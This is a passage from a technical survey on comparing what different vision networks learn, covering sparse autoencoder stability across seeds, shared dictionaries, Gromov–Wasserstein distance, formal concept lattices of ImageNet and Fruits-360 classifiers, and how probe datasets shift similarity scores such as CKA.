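Even for a single network, the concepts an autoencoder learns depend on its random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in those weights. When each learned 131,000 concepts for a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the concepts recurred across autoencoders. They found the same problem in several layers of three language models. They conclude that an autoencoder divides up the activations in a useful way but doesn't give a complete list of the features the model really uses.

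This can happen in the toy example, because "dog" and "snow" rebuild A exactly as well as "dog on snow" does. A joint dictionary guarantees that A and B use the same division, but another run could produce a different one. The conclusion that A and B have everything in common would still hold, but the count of shared concepts might change.

This makes one result from Universal Sparse Autoencoders hard to interpret. Thasarathan and colleagues compared their joint concepts with those of autoencoders trained separately on each network, counting a match when the cosine similarity was above 0.5. They found matches for 38% of the concepts in ViT, 26% in DINOv2 and 23% in SigLIP, and suggest that joint training discovers concepts that separate training misses. But their baseline was random vectors. If two separate autoencoders for the same network also agreed on only about 30% of their concepts,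 joint training might have added nothing new. The 1,000 concepts that co-fired most often agreed better with those of the separate autoencoders, so the widely shared concepts may also be the more reproducible ones.

The remedies for instability and false exclusivity may conflict. Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders with an L1 penalty were more stable across seeds than TopK ones, even at the same level of sparsity. But Minder and colleagues recommend BatchTopK because of the errors that the L1 penalty causes. BatchTopK may be more stable than ordinary TopK, but this needs testing.

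*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites the Archetypal SAE, an autoencoder designed for greater stability in vision models. A simpler precaution is to repeat the training and trust mainly the concepts that reappear. When Jiralerspong and Bricken trained their main crosscoder with three seeds, the broad concept for Communist Party positions appeared every time, but the concept for American exceptionalism appeared only twice. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues used the same seed in all their experiments, so their results don't show how much SPARC's concepts would vary between seeds.

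### What a common index costs

The main advantage of a joint dictionary is that each concept has the same index in every network. Once someone has worked out what concept 279 responds to, the interpretation applies, at least approximately, to every network in the dictionary. With separate dictionaries of 8,192 concepts for ten networks, someone would have to interpret up to 81,920 concepts and then match them across 45 pairs of networks. The shared code also lets us translate directly between networks by encoding activations from one and decoding them into another.

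Sharing concepts makes each network's own reconstruction less accurate. The universal dictionary reached an R² of 0.77 for DINOv2, 0.61 for SigLIP and 0.59 for ViT, compared with about 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7 for separate autoencoders. For SPARC, shared selection increased the normalised error within each network by 0.03 to 0.06 but reduced the error between networks by 0.04 to 0.16.

The extra training is practical at this scale. SPARC reconstructs every network's activations from every network's code, so the work grows with the square of the number of networks. With activations already stored, training took under 25 minutes for three networks and about two hours for ten on one H100, a powerful graphics processor. The universal dictionary for three networks took about three days on an older processor, probably in large part because it used many patches per image.

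The result also depends on which networks we include, which is a harder problem. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues trained SPARC on several combinations of encoders, including Swin, a transformer that processes images at several scales. The table shows the R² for rebuilding DINOv2 and Swin from their own codes. A negative R² means the rebuilding is less accurate than always predicting the average.

| Encoders in the dictionary | DINOv2 | Swin |
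|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, Swin and ViT | 0.72 | −1.57 |
| DINOv2 and both CLIP encoders | 0.69 | Not included |
| Five image encoders | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Five image and five text encoders | 0.38 | 0.45 |

DINOv2's activations were the same in every row, but adding text encoders roughly halved the share of them that the dictionary could explain. Concepts that all ten encoders could use may have displaced concepts that are hard to express in captions. Swin's failure in the smallest group is more likely a training problem, since the same encoder worked reasonably well in larger groups. Either way, the number of concepts that DINOv2 and Swin seem to share would depend on what else was in the dictionary, and adding another network would require retraining it.

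None of these dictionaries included a convolutional network. They show that transformers with different training, and in some cases different designs, can share a code, but not how many concepts a joint dictionary would find in both a ResNet and a vision transformer.

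## Comparing networks with formal concept analysis

Concept vectors, regressions and shared dictionaries all require some training before we can compare two networks. *Formal Conceptual Views in Neural Networks* (Hirth and Hanika, 2022) avoids this by using numbers that every trained image classifier already contains. The preprint, since revised, describes a network in two ways. The first treats images and classes as points in a space and compares networks by the distances between these points. The second turns the same numbers into a table of yes-or-no attributes and extracts concepts from it with formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics that defines a concept as a set of objects together with the attributes they share.

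### Images and classes in one space

Both descriptions use the last hidden layer, the one just before the output. If O(g) is the list of that layer's activations on image g, the network's score for class c is

O(g) · W(c) + b(c)

where W(c) is a list of weights, one per neuron, and b(c) is a constant called the bias. The class with the highest score is the network's answer.

Hirth and Hanika call the matrix with one row O(g) per image the object view. This is the same as the layer's representation. The class view has one row W(c) per class. Both have one column per neuron, so images and classes are points in the same space, and we can measure the distance between any two of them.

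In network A, for example, the weights could be (1, 0) for "dog" and (−1, 0) for "cat". The image of a dog on snow has activations (1, 1), which are 1 away from "dog" and 2.24 away from "cat". The other three images are also closer to the right class, so a rule that picks the nearest class gives the same answers as the network. The rule's fidelity is the share of images on which it agrees with the network.

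Hirth and Hanika measured fidelity for 24 networks included with the TensorFlow software library, using the 100,000 images of an ImageNet test set. With Euclidean distance, fidelity was at least 0.93 for 22 of the networks. The highest value was 0.999, for ResNet152V2 and Inception-ResNetV2, and the lowest was 0.575, for MobileNetV1. Cosine similarity gave lower fidelity for every network, and only 0.314 for ResNet152V2.

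The formula for distance explains much of this pattern:

‖O(g) − W(c)‖² = ‖O(g)‖² + ‖W(c)‖² − 2 O(g) · W(c)

The first term is the same for every class, so the nearest class is the one with the largest O(g) · W(c) − ‖W(c)‖²/2. The network picks the class with the largest O(g) · W(c) + b(c), so the two rules differ only in the last term. When activations are large, the dot product outweighs that term and the two rules nearly always give the same class. ResNet152V2 had an average activation of 94. MobileNetV1 averaged 0.4, and its biases varied more between classes than any other network's, which probably explains its low fidelity. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the length of W(c), and the effect of this division doesn't shrink as activations grow.

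High fidelity is almost guaranteed because the two views contain everything the output layer uses except the biases, so it doesn't show that the views capture concepts. It also can't validate a comparison between networks, since each measurement involves only one network. For example, the nearest-class rule has a fidelity of 1 for all three toy networks, even though C has no neuron for snow.

### Gromov–Wasserstein distance

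Two networks usually have different numbers of neurons in their last hidden layers, so we can't measure the distance from a point in one to a point in the other. But we can compare the distances within each network. The Gromov–Wasserstein distance looks for the way of pairing up the points that makes these distances agree best:

GW = min over Π of ( Σᵢⱼₖₗ |d(i, k) − d′(j, l)|^p Πᵢⱼ Πₖₗ )^(1/p)

Here d(i, k) is the distance between images i and k in the first network, and d′(j, l) is the distance between images j and l in the second. Πᵢⱼ is the weight given to matching image i in the first network with image j in the second. With N images, the weights for each image in either network sum to 1/N. The sum in the formula is larger when two images that are close together in one network are matched with two that are far apart in the other. The exponent p is at least 1 and determines how heavily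 large mismatches count. Some definitions include an extra constant factor.

Like soft matching, this is optimal transport, but the weights pair images instead of neurons. *Geometry and Stability of Supervised Learning Problems* (2024) credits Sturm (2006) with the first formulation of this kind, and Hirth and Hanika take theirs from Mémoli (2011). They also considered the related Gromov–Hausdorff distance, but it was infeasible to compute for so many points.

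In network A, the four images form a square with sides of length 2. The dog on snow and the cat on grass are at opposite corners. The four images form squares of the same size in B and C, but in C the dog on snow is opposite the cat on snow. The table shows the results with p = 1.

| Pair | CKA | Gromov–Wasserstein distance | Distance with each image paired with itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
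| A and C | 0.5 | 0 | 0.41 |

The Gromov–Wasserstein distance doesn't distinguish B from C. It is 0 for C because the best pairing swaps the cat on snow and the cat on grass between A and C, which makes all the distances between points agree. It compares only the shapes of the two sets of points, not which image is where. If each image must be paired with itself, the distance between A and C is no longer 0.

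Thousands of real photographs are unlikely to form such a symmetrical shape, so a perfect score for the wrong pairing is mainly a feature of the toy example. But both networks have seen the same images, so we already know the right pairing, and allowing different images to be paired discards that information. The distance is better suited to cases where we don't know the pairing. Oizumi Lab's *Toolbox for Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport (GWTune)* includes simulated data that illustrate the difference between supervised alignment, which uses known pairs, and unsupervised alignment, which has to find them. The share of images that unsupervised alignment pairs with themselves would itself be a useful result. A high share would be strong evidence that two networks organise the images alike, because nothing in the calculation favours the right pairs.

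Hirth and Hanika stress that the distance doesn't depend on the order of the neurons. This is an advantage over comparing weights entry by entry, but not over CKA, which has the same property. Rotation doesn't change either measure.

Unlike CKA, the Gromov–Wasserstein distance depends on the scale of the activations. If we double all of A's activations and halve its output weights, the network gives the same answers. Its CKA with the original is still 1, but the Gromov–Wasserstein distance between the original and rescaled object views is 1.71, more than four times the distance between A and C with the images correctly paired. Dividing each network's distances by their average would remove this dependence on scale.

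The 2022 study doesn't compare its distances with CKA, so it gives no evidence that they measure conceptual similarity better. The Gromov–Wasserstein distance does have one practical advantage in that it can compare networks that share neither images nor classes. Comparing the 24 networks didn't require this, because they all had the same 1,000 classes and were tested on the same images.

### Twenty-four ImageNet networks

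Hirth and Hanika compared 24 networks, using a tenth of the test images for each. They gave every image the same weight and computed the distances between the networks in the object view, then did the same for the classes in the class view. They displayed the distances as coloured grids and looked for clusters, which often corresponded to related architectures. The object view showed two clusters, and the class view divided the networks more finely.

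For comparison, they calculated how often each pair of networks gave an image the same label. By this measure, almost all the networks looked very different. The exceptions were VGG16, VGG19, ResNet50 and the eight EfficientNets, a family of convolutional networks in several sizes. The Gromov–Wasserstein distance therefore revealed groups of networks that label agreement didn't.

These groups may partly reflect the size of each network's activations and output weights. Hirth and Hanika mention no rescaling in their 2022 description of the comparison, and the standard deviations they report for these values vary greatly between families.

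| Family | Spread of activations | Spread of output weights |
|---|---|---|
| VGG | 1.4 to 1.5 | 0.008 |
| DenseNet | 4.2 to 5.5 | 0.036 to 0.049 |
| ResNet, second version | 75 to 187 | 0.026 to 0.028 |
| EfficientNet | 0.14 to 0.32 | 0.041 to 0.068 |

The spread of the activations alone would be enough to sort these networks into their families. Without rescaling, an EfficientNet would be far from a ResNet152V2 even if the two arranged the images in the same shape. The output weights vary less, so this problem is smaller for the finer clusters in the class view, though still present. Repeating the comparison with rescaled distances would show how much of the clustering remains.

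The low agreement on labels is odd as well. Two networks that are each right 75% of the time must give the same label to at least half of the images. The networks that did agree have TensorFlow versions that take pixel values between 0 and 255, while most of the others take much smaller values. If the researchers didn't rescale the pixels separately for each network, many of the networks received distorted images. This would also help to explain why the average activation was 19.9 in the second version of ResNet50 but only 0.5 in the first. This is only a conjecture, but someone could check it in the published code. Such an error would not affect the class view, which depends only on the weights. For both reasons, the class view seems to be the more reliable comparison.

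The comparison also lacks a control with random weights. Networks from one family share a layer width, an initialisation method and often a training procedure, which could make their distances similar even if they had not learned the same concepts. University of Kassel's *Sanity Checks for Conceptual Views on Neural Networks* (2023), a short description of a proposed student project, suggests testing how conceptual views from different architectures respond to randomised weights. If the same clusters appeared with randomised weights, they would be weak evidence of what the networks had learned.

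All 24 networks are convolutional. The definitions should carry over to a vision transformer that has a final layer of activations and one list of weights per class, but the study doesn't test this. It also includes only one trained copy of each network, so we don't know whether two copies of ResNet50 trained from different random initial weights would be closer to each other than to a DenseNet.

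### From activations to formal concepts

The distance is a single number and can't identify a shared concept. To find shared concepts, Hirth and Hanika convert each view into a table of crosses, which they call the symbolic view. An image gets a cross for a neuron if the neuron's activation on that image is above a threshold, and a class gets one if its weight for the neuron is above a second threshold. They usually set both thresholds to 0. They can also add a negated attribute for each neuron, with a cross wherever the original has none.

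With positive attributes only, network A has this table.

| Image | a1 | a2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dog on snow | × | × |
| Dog on grass | × | |
| Cat on snow | | × |
| Cat on grass | | |

A formal concept consists of a set of objects and a set of attributes, where the attributes are exactly those that all the objects have, and the objects are exactly those that have all the attributes. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the standard names, extent for the set of objects and intent for the set of attributes. *Triadic Concept Analysis for Logic Interpretation of Simple Artificial Networks* (2026) explains that a formal concept is a rectangle of crosses in the table that we can't enlarge, once we have reordered the rows and columns to bring the crosses together.

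The two dogs and the attribute a1 form a formal concept. The dog on grass alone doesn't form one with a1, because the dog on snow also has a1. The dog on snow and both attributes form another formal concept. All four images and the empty set of attributes also form one, because no attribute applies to every image.

| Network | Extents of its formal concepts |
|---|---|
| A | All four images; both dogs; both snow images; dog on snow |
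| B | All four images; dog on snow; dog on grass; no images |
| C | All four images; both dogs; dog on grass with cat on snow; dog on grass |

One formal concept is below another if its extent is contained in the other's. In A, "dog on snow" is below "both dogs" and "both snow images", which are below "all four images". This order forms a concept lattice, in which any group of concepts has a most general concept below all of them and a most specific one above all of them. The lattice, unlike a list of labels, therefore shows how a network's concepts combine.

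All three lattices have four concepts, but their contents differ. A and B share two of their six distinct extents, and so do A and C. In both pairs, one shared extent is the set of all images, which belongs to every such lattice. The other is "dog on snow" for A and B, and "both dogs" for A and C.

With the negated attributes added, A and C have ten formal concepts each and B has seven. A shares 5 of 12 distinct extents with B and 8 of 12 with C, so C now looks more similar to A than B does. B's lattice is also sensitive to the threshold, because half of its activations are exactly 0. If we lower the threshold to −0.1 and use only the positive attributes, both of B's neurons apply to both dogs, and "both dogs" becomes one of its formal concepts, even though no information in B has changed.

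The method's Gromov–Wasserstein distance is unaffected by rotation, but its formal concepts depend on the neuron axes. Two networks that are close by this distance may therefore not have similar lattices.

### Why the tables fail for many ReLU networks

Hirth and Hanika tested the symbolic view by repeating the nearest-class rule with crosses instead of numbers. The rule picks the class whose row of crosses is most similar to the image's row. The results for six of the ImageNet networks are below. Swish is similar to ReLU but smoother, and it allows small negative activations.

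| Network | Activation function | Fidelity with numbers | Fidelity with crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | ReLU | 0.945 | 0.552 |
| DenseNet201 | ReLU | 0.972 | 0.000 |
| MobileNetV1 | ReLU | 0.575 | 0.036 |
| ResNet152V2 | ReLU | 0.999 | 0.000 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Swish | 0.944 | 0.758 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | Swish | 0.985 | 0.957 |

For DenseNet201 and ResNet152V2, the symbolic view almost never gives the same class as the network. Yet in all 24 networks, every class had its own pattern of crosses, from which Hirth and Hanika conclude that the symbolic view could in theory support perfect classification. But distinct class patterns are of little use if the images' patterns don't resemble them. Distinct patterns are also easy to obtain, because each class has more than a thousand weights, and even if their signs were random, two classes would almost certainly have different patterns.

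Hirth and Hanika suggest that ReLU causes the problem because its activations are never negative, which makes the negated attributes hard to construct. The averaging after the ReLU in many of these networks probably matters too. DenseNet and ResNet average each channel over the whole image, and the average is above 0 if the channel is active anywhere. Nearly every neuron then gets a cross for nearly every image, so the images become almost indistinguishable. VGG16 doesn't average its last hidden layer this way, and its fidelity is much higher.

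A second experiment fits this explanation. Hirth and Hanika trained a small convolutional network on Fruits-360, a set of photographs of 131 kinds of fruit and vegetables. They varied the activation function and the width of the last hidden layer, from 16 to 512 neurons, and trained ten copies for each setting. This layer did not average over the picture. Tanh, one of the activation functions, maps every value into the range from −1 to 1.

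| Activation function | Fidelity with crosses, 16 neurons | Fidelity with crosses, 512 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Tanh | 94.3% | 97.6% |
| ReLU | 79.9% | 88.2% |
| Swish | 77.1% | 86.7% |
| None (linear) | 55.5% | 81.5% |

ReLU did about as well as Swish. A threshold of 0 split its activations roughly 55 to 45, so the crosses still carried information about the image. Tanh did best, with an almost even split. Thresholds based on means and medians, including a separate median for each neuron, gave lower fidelity than a threshold of 0.

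They recommend Tanh on this evidence, but none of the 24 ImageNet networks uses it. Getting a faithful table for most of those networks would require replacing or adding layers and retraining, and the table would then describe a different network. Tanh was also less accurate than ReLU with 16 neurons (90.5% versus 93.7%), though this gap disappeared at 512 neurons.

### Five networks that recognise fruit

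For the comparison with formal concepts, Hirth and Hanika trained five networks on Fruits-360. One was the small network that came with the dataset. The others were VGG16, ResNet50, Inception-v3 and EfficientNet-B0, each with several new Tanh layers on top. All five ended in an extra layer of 16 Tanh neurons, which kept the table small enough for people to study. The small network was 93.6% accurate, and the others were 98.3% to 98.9%.

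This time the tables of crosses were faithful, with the nearest-class rule reaching a fidelity of 0.964 for the small network and at least 0.994 for the rest. Decision trees, which classify through a series of yes-or-no tests, reached fidelities between 0.879 and 0.988 on the crosses but at most 0.018 on the original numbers. Hirth and Hanika regard this as an advantage of the symbolic view. However, any tree that works on the crosses would also work on the numbers if it tested whether each number is above 0. So the numbers contain enough information for a good tree, and the failure probably comes from how the trees were trained.

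The next table gives the number of formal concepts in each network. The researchers also computed lattices for layers of 32 neurons, without the extra layer of 16.

| Network | 16 neurons | 16 neurons with negations | 32 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 6,517 | 130,969 | 155,416 |
| VGG16 | 5,200 | 126,487 | 193,516 |
| ResNet50 | 5,872 | 133,130 | 165,009 |
| Inception-v3 | 5,670 | 134,100 | 198,152 |
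| EfficientNet-B0 | 6,573 | 132,403 | 150,884 |

Hirth and Hanika treat the size of the lattice as an upper bound on the number of concepts a network has learned. Their lower bound is the number of meet-irreducible concepts, whose extents aren't intersections of other extents. In A, these are "both dogs" and "both snow images", and "dog on snow" is their intersection. A table can't have more meet-irreducible concepts than attributes, so with 16 positive attributes the lower bound is at most 16. The upper bound is over 5,000, so the two bounds hardly constrain the number of concepts.

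We can also learn almost nothing about the architectures from the sizes. Sixteen attributes allow at most 2¹⁶, or 65,536, formal concepts, a general limit that *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) also gives. If we filled a table of 131 fruits and 16 attributes by tossing a coin for each entry, it would have about 6,400 formal concepts on average, or about 139,000 with the negations. The trained networks come close to both numbers. Their order by size also changes with the number of neurons. EfficientNet-B0 has the largest lattice with 16 neurons and the smallest with 32, while VGG16 goes from the smallest to the second largest.

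Lattice size depends heavily on how the crosses are distributed in the table. *Formal Concept Lattices are Good Semantic Scaffolds for Concept-Based Learning* (2026) builds lattices from attributes of classes rather than from neurons. A table of 50 classes and 85 attributes had 64,315 formal concepts, while a larger table of 100 classes and 700 attributes had only 915.

The content of the lattices is more informative. For each network, Hirth and Hanika counted the formal concepts that contain each of four similar fruits (a red apple, a Pink Lady apple, a plum and a cherry) and those that contain each pair of these fruits. In the toy example, the two dogs share two formal concepts in A but only one in B, because A has a neuron that applies to both.

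In Inception-v3, one variety of cherry and the plum had identical crosses, so every formal concept that contained one also contained the other. The two were quite distinct in ResNet50. In EfficientNet-B0, the red apple and the Pink Lady had identical crosses. People can understand these differences between networks, which neither CKA nor the Gromov–Wasserstein distance would identify. The networks may still distinguish fruits with identical crosses, since two fruits can have weights with the same signs but different sizes.

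It is less clear that the architectures cause these differences. The 16 neurons belong to new layers of the same design in every network, and the researchers compared only one copy of each network. There are 8,515 pairs of fruits and 65,536 possible patterns, so even random patterns would produce at least one identical pair in about one network out of eight. Similar fruits are more likely than that to share a pattern. A second training run of Inception-v3 might well merge a different pair or none. The experiment with activation functions had ten copies per setting, which could have been used to check this, but Hirth and Hanika report only the copies' accuracy, fidelity and distributions of values.

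### Naming and matching the concepts

A formal concept includes a list of the fruits it covers but no name for the property they share. To name these properties, Hirth and Hanika collected the colours, shapes and biological families of the fruits, partly from the English and German Wikipedia. They link a neuron to a property if the set of fruits with a cross for the neuron is similar to the set of fruits with the property. This resembles the overlap scores used to label neurons, but compares whole classes instead of regions in images. They also use a search procedure called subgroup discovery to look for logical combinations of properties that pick out a given group of fruits.

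One of the resulting rules links the absence of neuron 13 to fruits that are not brown, stained, orange or star-shaped. Another predicts an orange from the absence of neurons 9, 13 and 14, with a confidence of about 0.54. It is wrong almost half the time, but still far better than chance if only a few of the 131 classes are oranges. In general, the descriptions based on fruit properties picked out pure but incomplete groups.

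These rules describe one network at a time, because the numbering of the neurons doesn't carry over to another network. Extents can be compared across networks, because every network in the study classifies the same 131 fruits. We could therefore count the extents that two lattices share, as in the toy example. Hirth and Hanika didn't do this for their five networks.

Such a count would need some tolerance for small differences. If one weight for one fruit moves from just below 0 to just above it, that fruit joins the extent of every formal concept for which it lacked only that attribute. An exact comparison would treat all those concepts as different, even though each pair of extents differs by one fruit. A more robust comparison would match each extent with the most similar one in the other lattice and measure their overlap. It would also need a baseline from tables with random crosses,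 because two lattices with thousands of small extents will have some in common by chance.

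## How images, training data and random seeds change the result

The training images influence which concepts a network learns, and the probe images determine which of those concepts a comparison can detect. The two sets are easy to confuse because researchers often use ImageNet for both. Suppose two networks seem to share no neuron for zebras. They may both lack the concept because their training images included no zebras, or they may both have it but the comparison missed it because the probe images included none.

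Besides images and architecture, networks can differ because of their random starting weights or their training objectives, such as predicting class labels or matching pictures to captions.

### Dogs on grass

Suppose we keep only two of the four toy images, the dog on grass and the cat on snow. A neuron for dogs then has the activations (1, −1), and so does a neuron for grass. Their correlation is 1, and the grass neuron fits the label "dog" perfectly. The CKA between A and C rises from 0.5 to 1, because C's second neuron has the same activation on both images and centring removes it.

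Two properties are rarely this strongly correlated in real image collections, but a weaker correlation also distorts the scores. The table assumes a large probe dataset with equal numbers of dogs and cats, where the share of dogs on grass equals the share of cats on snow.

| Dogs on grass, cats on snow | Correlation of dog and grass neurons | Overlap of grass neuron with "dog" | CKA of A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
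| 50% | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The networks are the same in every row. When 75% of the images show dogs on grass or cats on snow, a dog neuron and a grass neuron reach a correlation of 0.5, the threshold *Convergent Learning* used. Adding more photographs in the same proportions doesn't help distinguish the neurons. We need photographs of dogs on snow and cats on grass, and it helps to score them separately because the two neurons disagree only on those images.

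### ImageNet

Nearly all of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are kinds of object, including more than a hundred dog breeds, and almost none are human activities. People appear in many photographs, mostly because they are holding, wearing or using something that has its own class. RSVC could find a concept for hands lifting a barbell because "barbell" is a class. There is no class for waving or dancing, so a comparison could easily miss a difference in how two networks represent them.

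The imbalance also affects CKA, which gives more weight to concepts that vary more. With ten photographs per class, the probe dataset has over 1,000 pictures of dogs. A neuron that is 1 for dogs and 0 otherwise has a variance of about 0.09, compared with 0.001 for a similar neuron that detects a single class. If two networks share both neurons, the dog neuron adds about 8,000 times as much to the numerator of CKA. Two networks could therefore score highly because they both separate dogs from everything else.

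Networks trained on ImageNet learn to tell dog breeds apart, so the training set also affects which concepts they develop. Li and colleagues saw the effect of training classes when they trained one ResNet-50 on ImageNet's artificial classes and another on its natural ones. If we train and probe two networks on ImageNet and find many dog concepts, we can't tell whether these reflect the architecture, the training classes or the number of dogs in the probe dataset.

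### Birds and fruit

Fine-grained datasets hold the broad category fixed. CUB-200 contains photographs of 200 bird species, with labels for attributes such as bill shape and wing colour. These labels let researchers test whether each network represents a given attribute, without guessing a concept's meaning from a few pictures.

But a labelled attribute may be hard to predict from a network's activations. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained linear classifiers for 112 CUB attributes on the activations of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18. They measured each classifier's average precision, which is 100% if it ranks every image with the attribute above every image without it. To compare attributes with species, they adjusted the scores as if each attribute or species occurred in one image out of 200. The median adjusted score was 2.3%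 for attributes and 65.9% for species.

The adjustment makes the attributes look harder to detect than they are in practice. Suppose 30% of the birds have a certain wing colour, and a classifier accepts 80% of these and wrongly accepts 10% of the others. About 77% of the images it accepts show birds with that colour. If one bird in 200 had the colour, the same classifier would be right for just 4% of the images it accepted. A low score therefore doesn't show that a network lacks the attribute, but it is a reason to check how well a concept vector works in each network before comparing the vectors.

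NABirds is larger, with several hundred kinds of bird. Kondapaneni and colleagues used it for their test with a planted pink square and for comparing random starts. Both bird datasets keep their natural backgrounds, so ducks are still associated with water, much as dogs are with grass. Using only bird images also hides differences on other subjects, since two networks that represent plumage similarly can still represent vehicles differently.

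Fruits-360, which Hirth and Hanika used for their lattices, avoids the background problem by showing each fruit alone against white, but it can't reveal concepts that involve the surroundings. Many of its photographs also show the same piece of fruit from slightly different angles, so the dataset has far fewer independent examples than images. Two networks might agree on every photograph of one apple because they both recognise that particular apple.

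### One network, two probe datasets

Ramaswamy and colleagues measured the effect of the probe dataset by describing the same network twice, once with 19,733 images from ADE20k and once with 10,103 from Pascal. The network was a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. ADE20k and Pascal are both part of Broden, the probe dataset of Network Dissection.

With Network Dissection's method, 123 neurons passed the threshold on both datasets. About half of them had very different labels on the two datasets, although the network was the same. The number is 60 in the main text and 69 in the appendix's full list.

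| Neuron | Label from ADE20k | Overlap | Label from Pascal | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Plant | 0.082 | Potted plant | 0.194 |
| 239 | Pool table | 0.069 | Horse | 0.171 |
| 257 | Tent | 0.042 | Bus | 0.279 |
| 446 | Pool table | 0.193 | TV | 0.086 |

If these lists had come from two architectures, we might have concluded that half of their neurons detected different things. Polysemantic neurons could explain some of the changes, but only 7 of the 69 neurons passed the threshold of 0.04 for both of their labels. A higher threshold would remove weak labels, such as "tent" at 0.042, but it wouldn't remove every disagreement, because both labels for neuron 446 are well above 0.04.

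Ramaswamy and colleagues found a similar problem with concept vectors. For each of 32 concepts, they fitted one vector on ADE20k and another on Pascal. Most of the vectors detected their concept well, with an average area under the curve of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal. But the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08. Two random directions in the 512-neuron layer they used would typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.04 of zero, so the vectors were only slightly more alike than chance.

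The low cosine exaggerates the disagreement somewhat. Neurons in a layer often vary together, so two quite different sets of weights can give similar scores to the same photographs. A better test would apply both vectors to one set of images and correlate the scores. Comparing vectors learned from different halves of ADE20k would also help, since some of the difference may be due to the choice of training examples rather than the dataset.

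The researchers suspect that the distribution of the images is responsible. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images but only 0.5% of ADE20k's. Pictures of the same kind of scene also differ. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room. A "bed" vector from Pascal could therefore respond partly to sleeping cats.

They recommend choosing a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data. To check this, they suggest resetting the network's final layer and retraining it on the probe images to reproduce the network's original answers. When they did this, the new layer gave the same answer for 75.7% of images with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal, compared with 89.3% for a network trained on CUB and probed with CUB's test images. Because the new layer could use all the activations in the layer before it, an explanation limited to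 labelled concepts is unlikely to do better.

Choosing a probe dataset that resembles the training data is harder when we compare two networks. If one was trained on ImageNet and the other on captioned web images, no single probe dataset closely resembles both training sets. We could use one probe dataset for each network and report the results separately. Each dataset would favour the concepts of one network, but a difference between the networks that appeared on both datasets would be more convincing.

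### Sixty-four networks on 23 datasets

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested each method on only one network. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* examined 64 image networks, 24 convolutional and 40 transformers. The researchers computed the CKA for every pair of networks on each of 23 datasets, including ImageNet, flowers, pets, aircraft, satellite photographs and medical images, which gave 2,016 scores per dataset. They correlated the scores from each pair of datasets to see whether networks that were unusually similar to each other on one dataset were also unusually similar on the other.

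The average correlation was 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124. The ranking of pairs on one dataset is therefore a useful but imperfect guide to their ranking on another, accounting for somewhat more than half of the variance. The scores themselves were less stable than the rankings. For example, the networks in one group, most of them trained on class labels, looked very similar to one another on photographs of pets but not on ImageNet. Rankings from aircraft and medical images agreed poorly with those from almost every other dataset.

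The training objective affected this consistency most. Thirty networks had learned from class labels, 20 without labels (self-supervised), and 14 by matching images with text. Similarities among the self-supervised networks were the most consistent between datasets, while those between the class-label and image-text networks were the least consistent. Convolutional networks and transformers hardly differed in consistency, although comparisons between the two were slightly less consistent than comparisons within either type.

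Two networks with a CKA of 0.2 on every dataset would have perfectly consistent similarity but very different representations. The image-text networks had the most similar representations, but their similarities were less consistent across datasets than those of the self-supervised networks. Still, when mapped by their CKA scores, the networks clustered by training objective, with no obvious clusters for architecture or size.

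The training objective is confounded with the training data in this collection. Only image-text networks were trained on the largest datasets, and none of them were trained on ImageNet. The researchers partly addressed this with six reference networks, a ResNet-50 and a large vision transformer for each of the three objectives. The self-supervised group was again the most consistent, whichever reference network they compared it with. This makes architecture an unlikely explanation, but the six networks were still trained on different images.

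A smaller test varied only the training data, comparing four convolutional architectures trained on ImageNet with the same four trained on Places365. Similarities among the Places365 networks were more consistent across probe datasets than those among the ImageNet networks. The researchers suggest that a narrower training set leaves networks fewer ways to solve the task. This is plausible, but with four networks in each group, each correlation within a group is based on only six pairs.

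An advantage of fine-grained probe datasets, such as photographs of flowers or pets, was that pairs of networks with similar representations also tended to have similar accuracy. The researchers found no pairs on these datasets that were both very accurate and very different. The link between similarity and accuracy was weaker on ImageNet than on any other natural-image dataset, and many accurate networks had dissimilar representations there. The researchers suggest that ImageNet's varied classes and backgrounds allow several good strategies, whereas telling apart closely related flowers requires more specific features. The 23 datasets didn't include CUB-200, NABirds or Fruits-360, but the two bird datasets seem likely to behave like the flower and pet datasets.

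Changing the images can reverse a comparison between architectures. *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision* compared how well AlexNet and a vision transformer predicted brain activity. On natural photographs, AlexNet predicted the lower visual areas better and the transformer predicted the higher ones better, with a difference of at most 10 percentage points of explained variance. On synthetic images, the transformer was better in both, by up to 25 points, which reversed the ranking for the lower areas. The study compares each network with the brain rather than with the other network.

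### Looking for the effect of architecture

To isolate the effect of architecture, we have to hold everything else fixed. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* did this while varying the width and depth of convolutional networks. Networks that were large relative to their training set developed a long run of layers with nearly identical representations. The representations in this run differed from network to network, while those in the other layers were often similar across widths and depths. In 2021, Raghu and colleagues found that the early and late layers of a transformer are more alike than those of a convolutional network.

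Other early studies judged architectures by how well they matched the human brain. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well* (Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2021) compared nine architectures, both trained and untrained, with recordings of a brain area for object recognition. *What Can 5.17 Billion Regression Fits Tell Us About Artificial Models* (Conwell, 2021) reported that dropping convolution, as transformers do, made very little difference to how well a network predicted brain activity, while the training task had clear effects.

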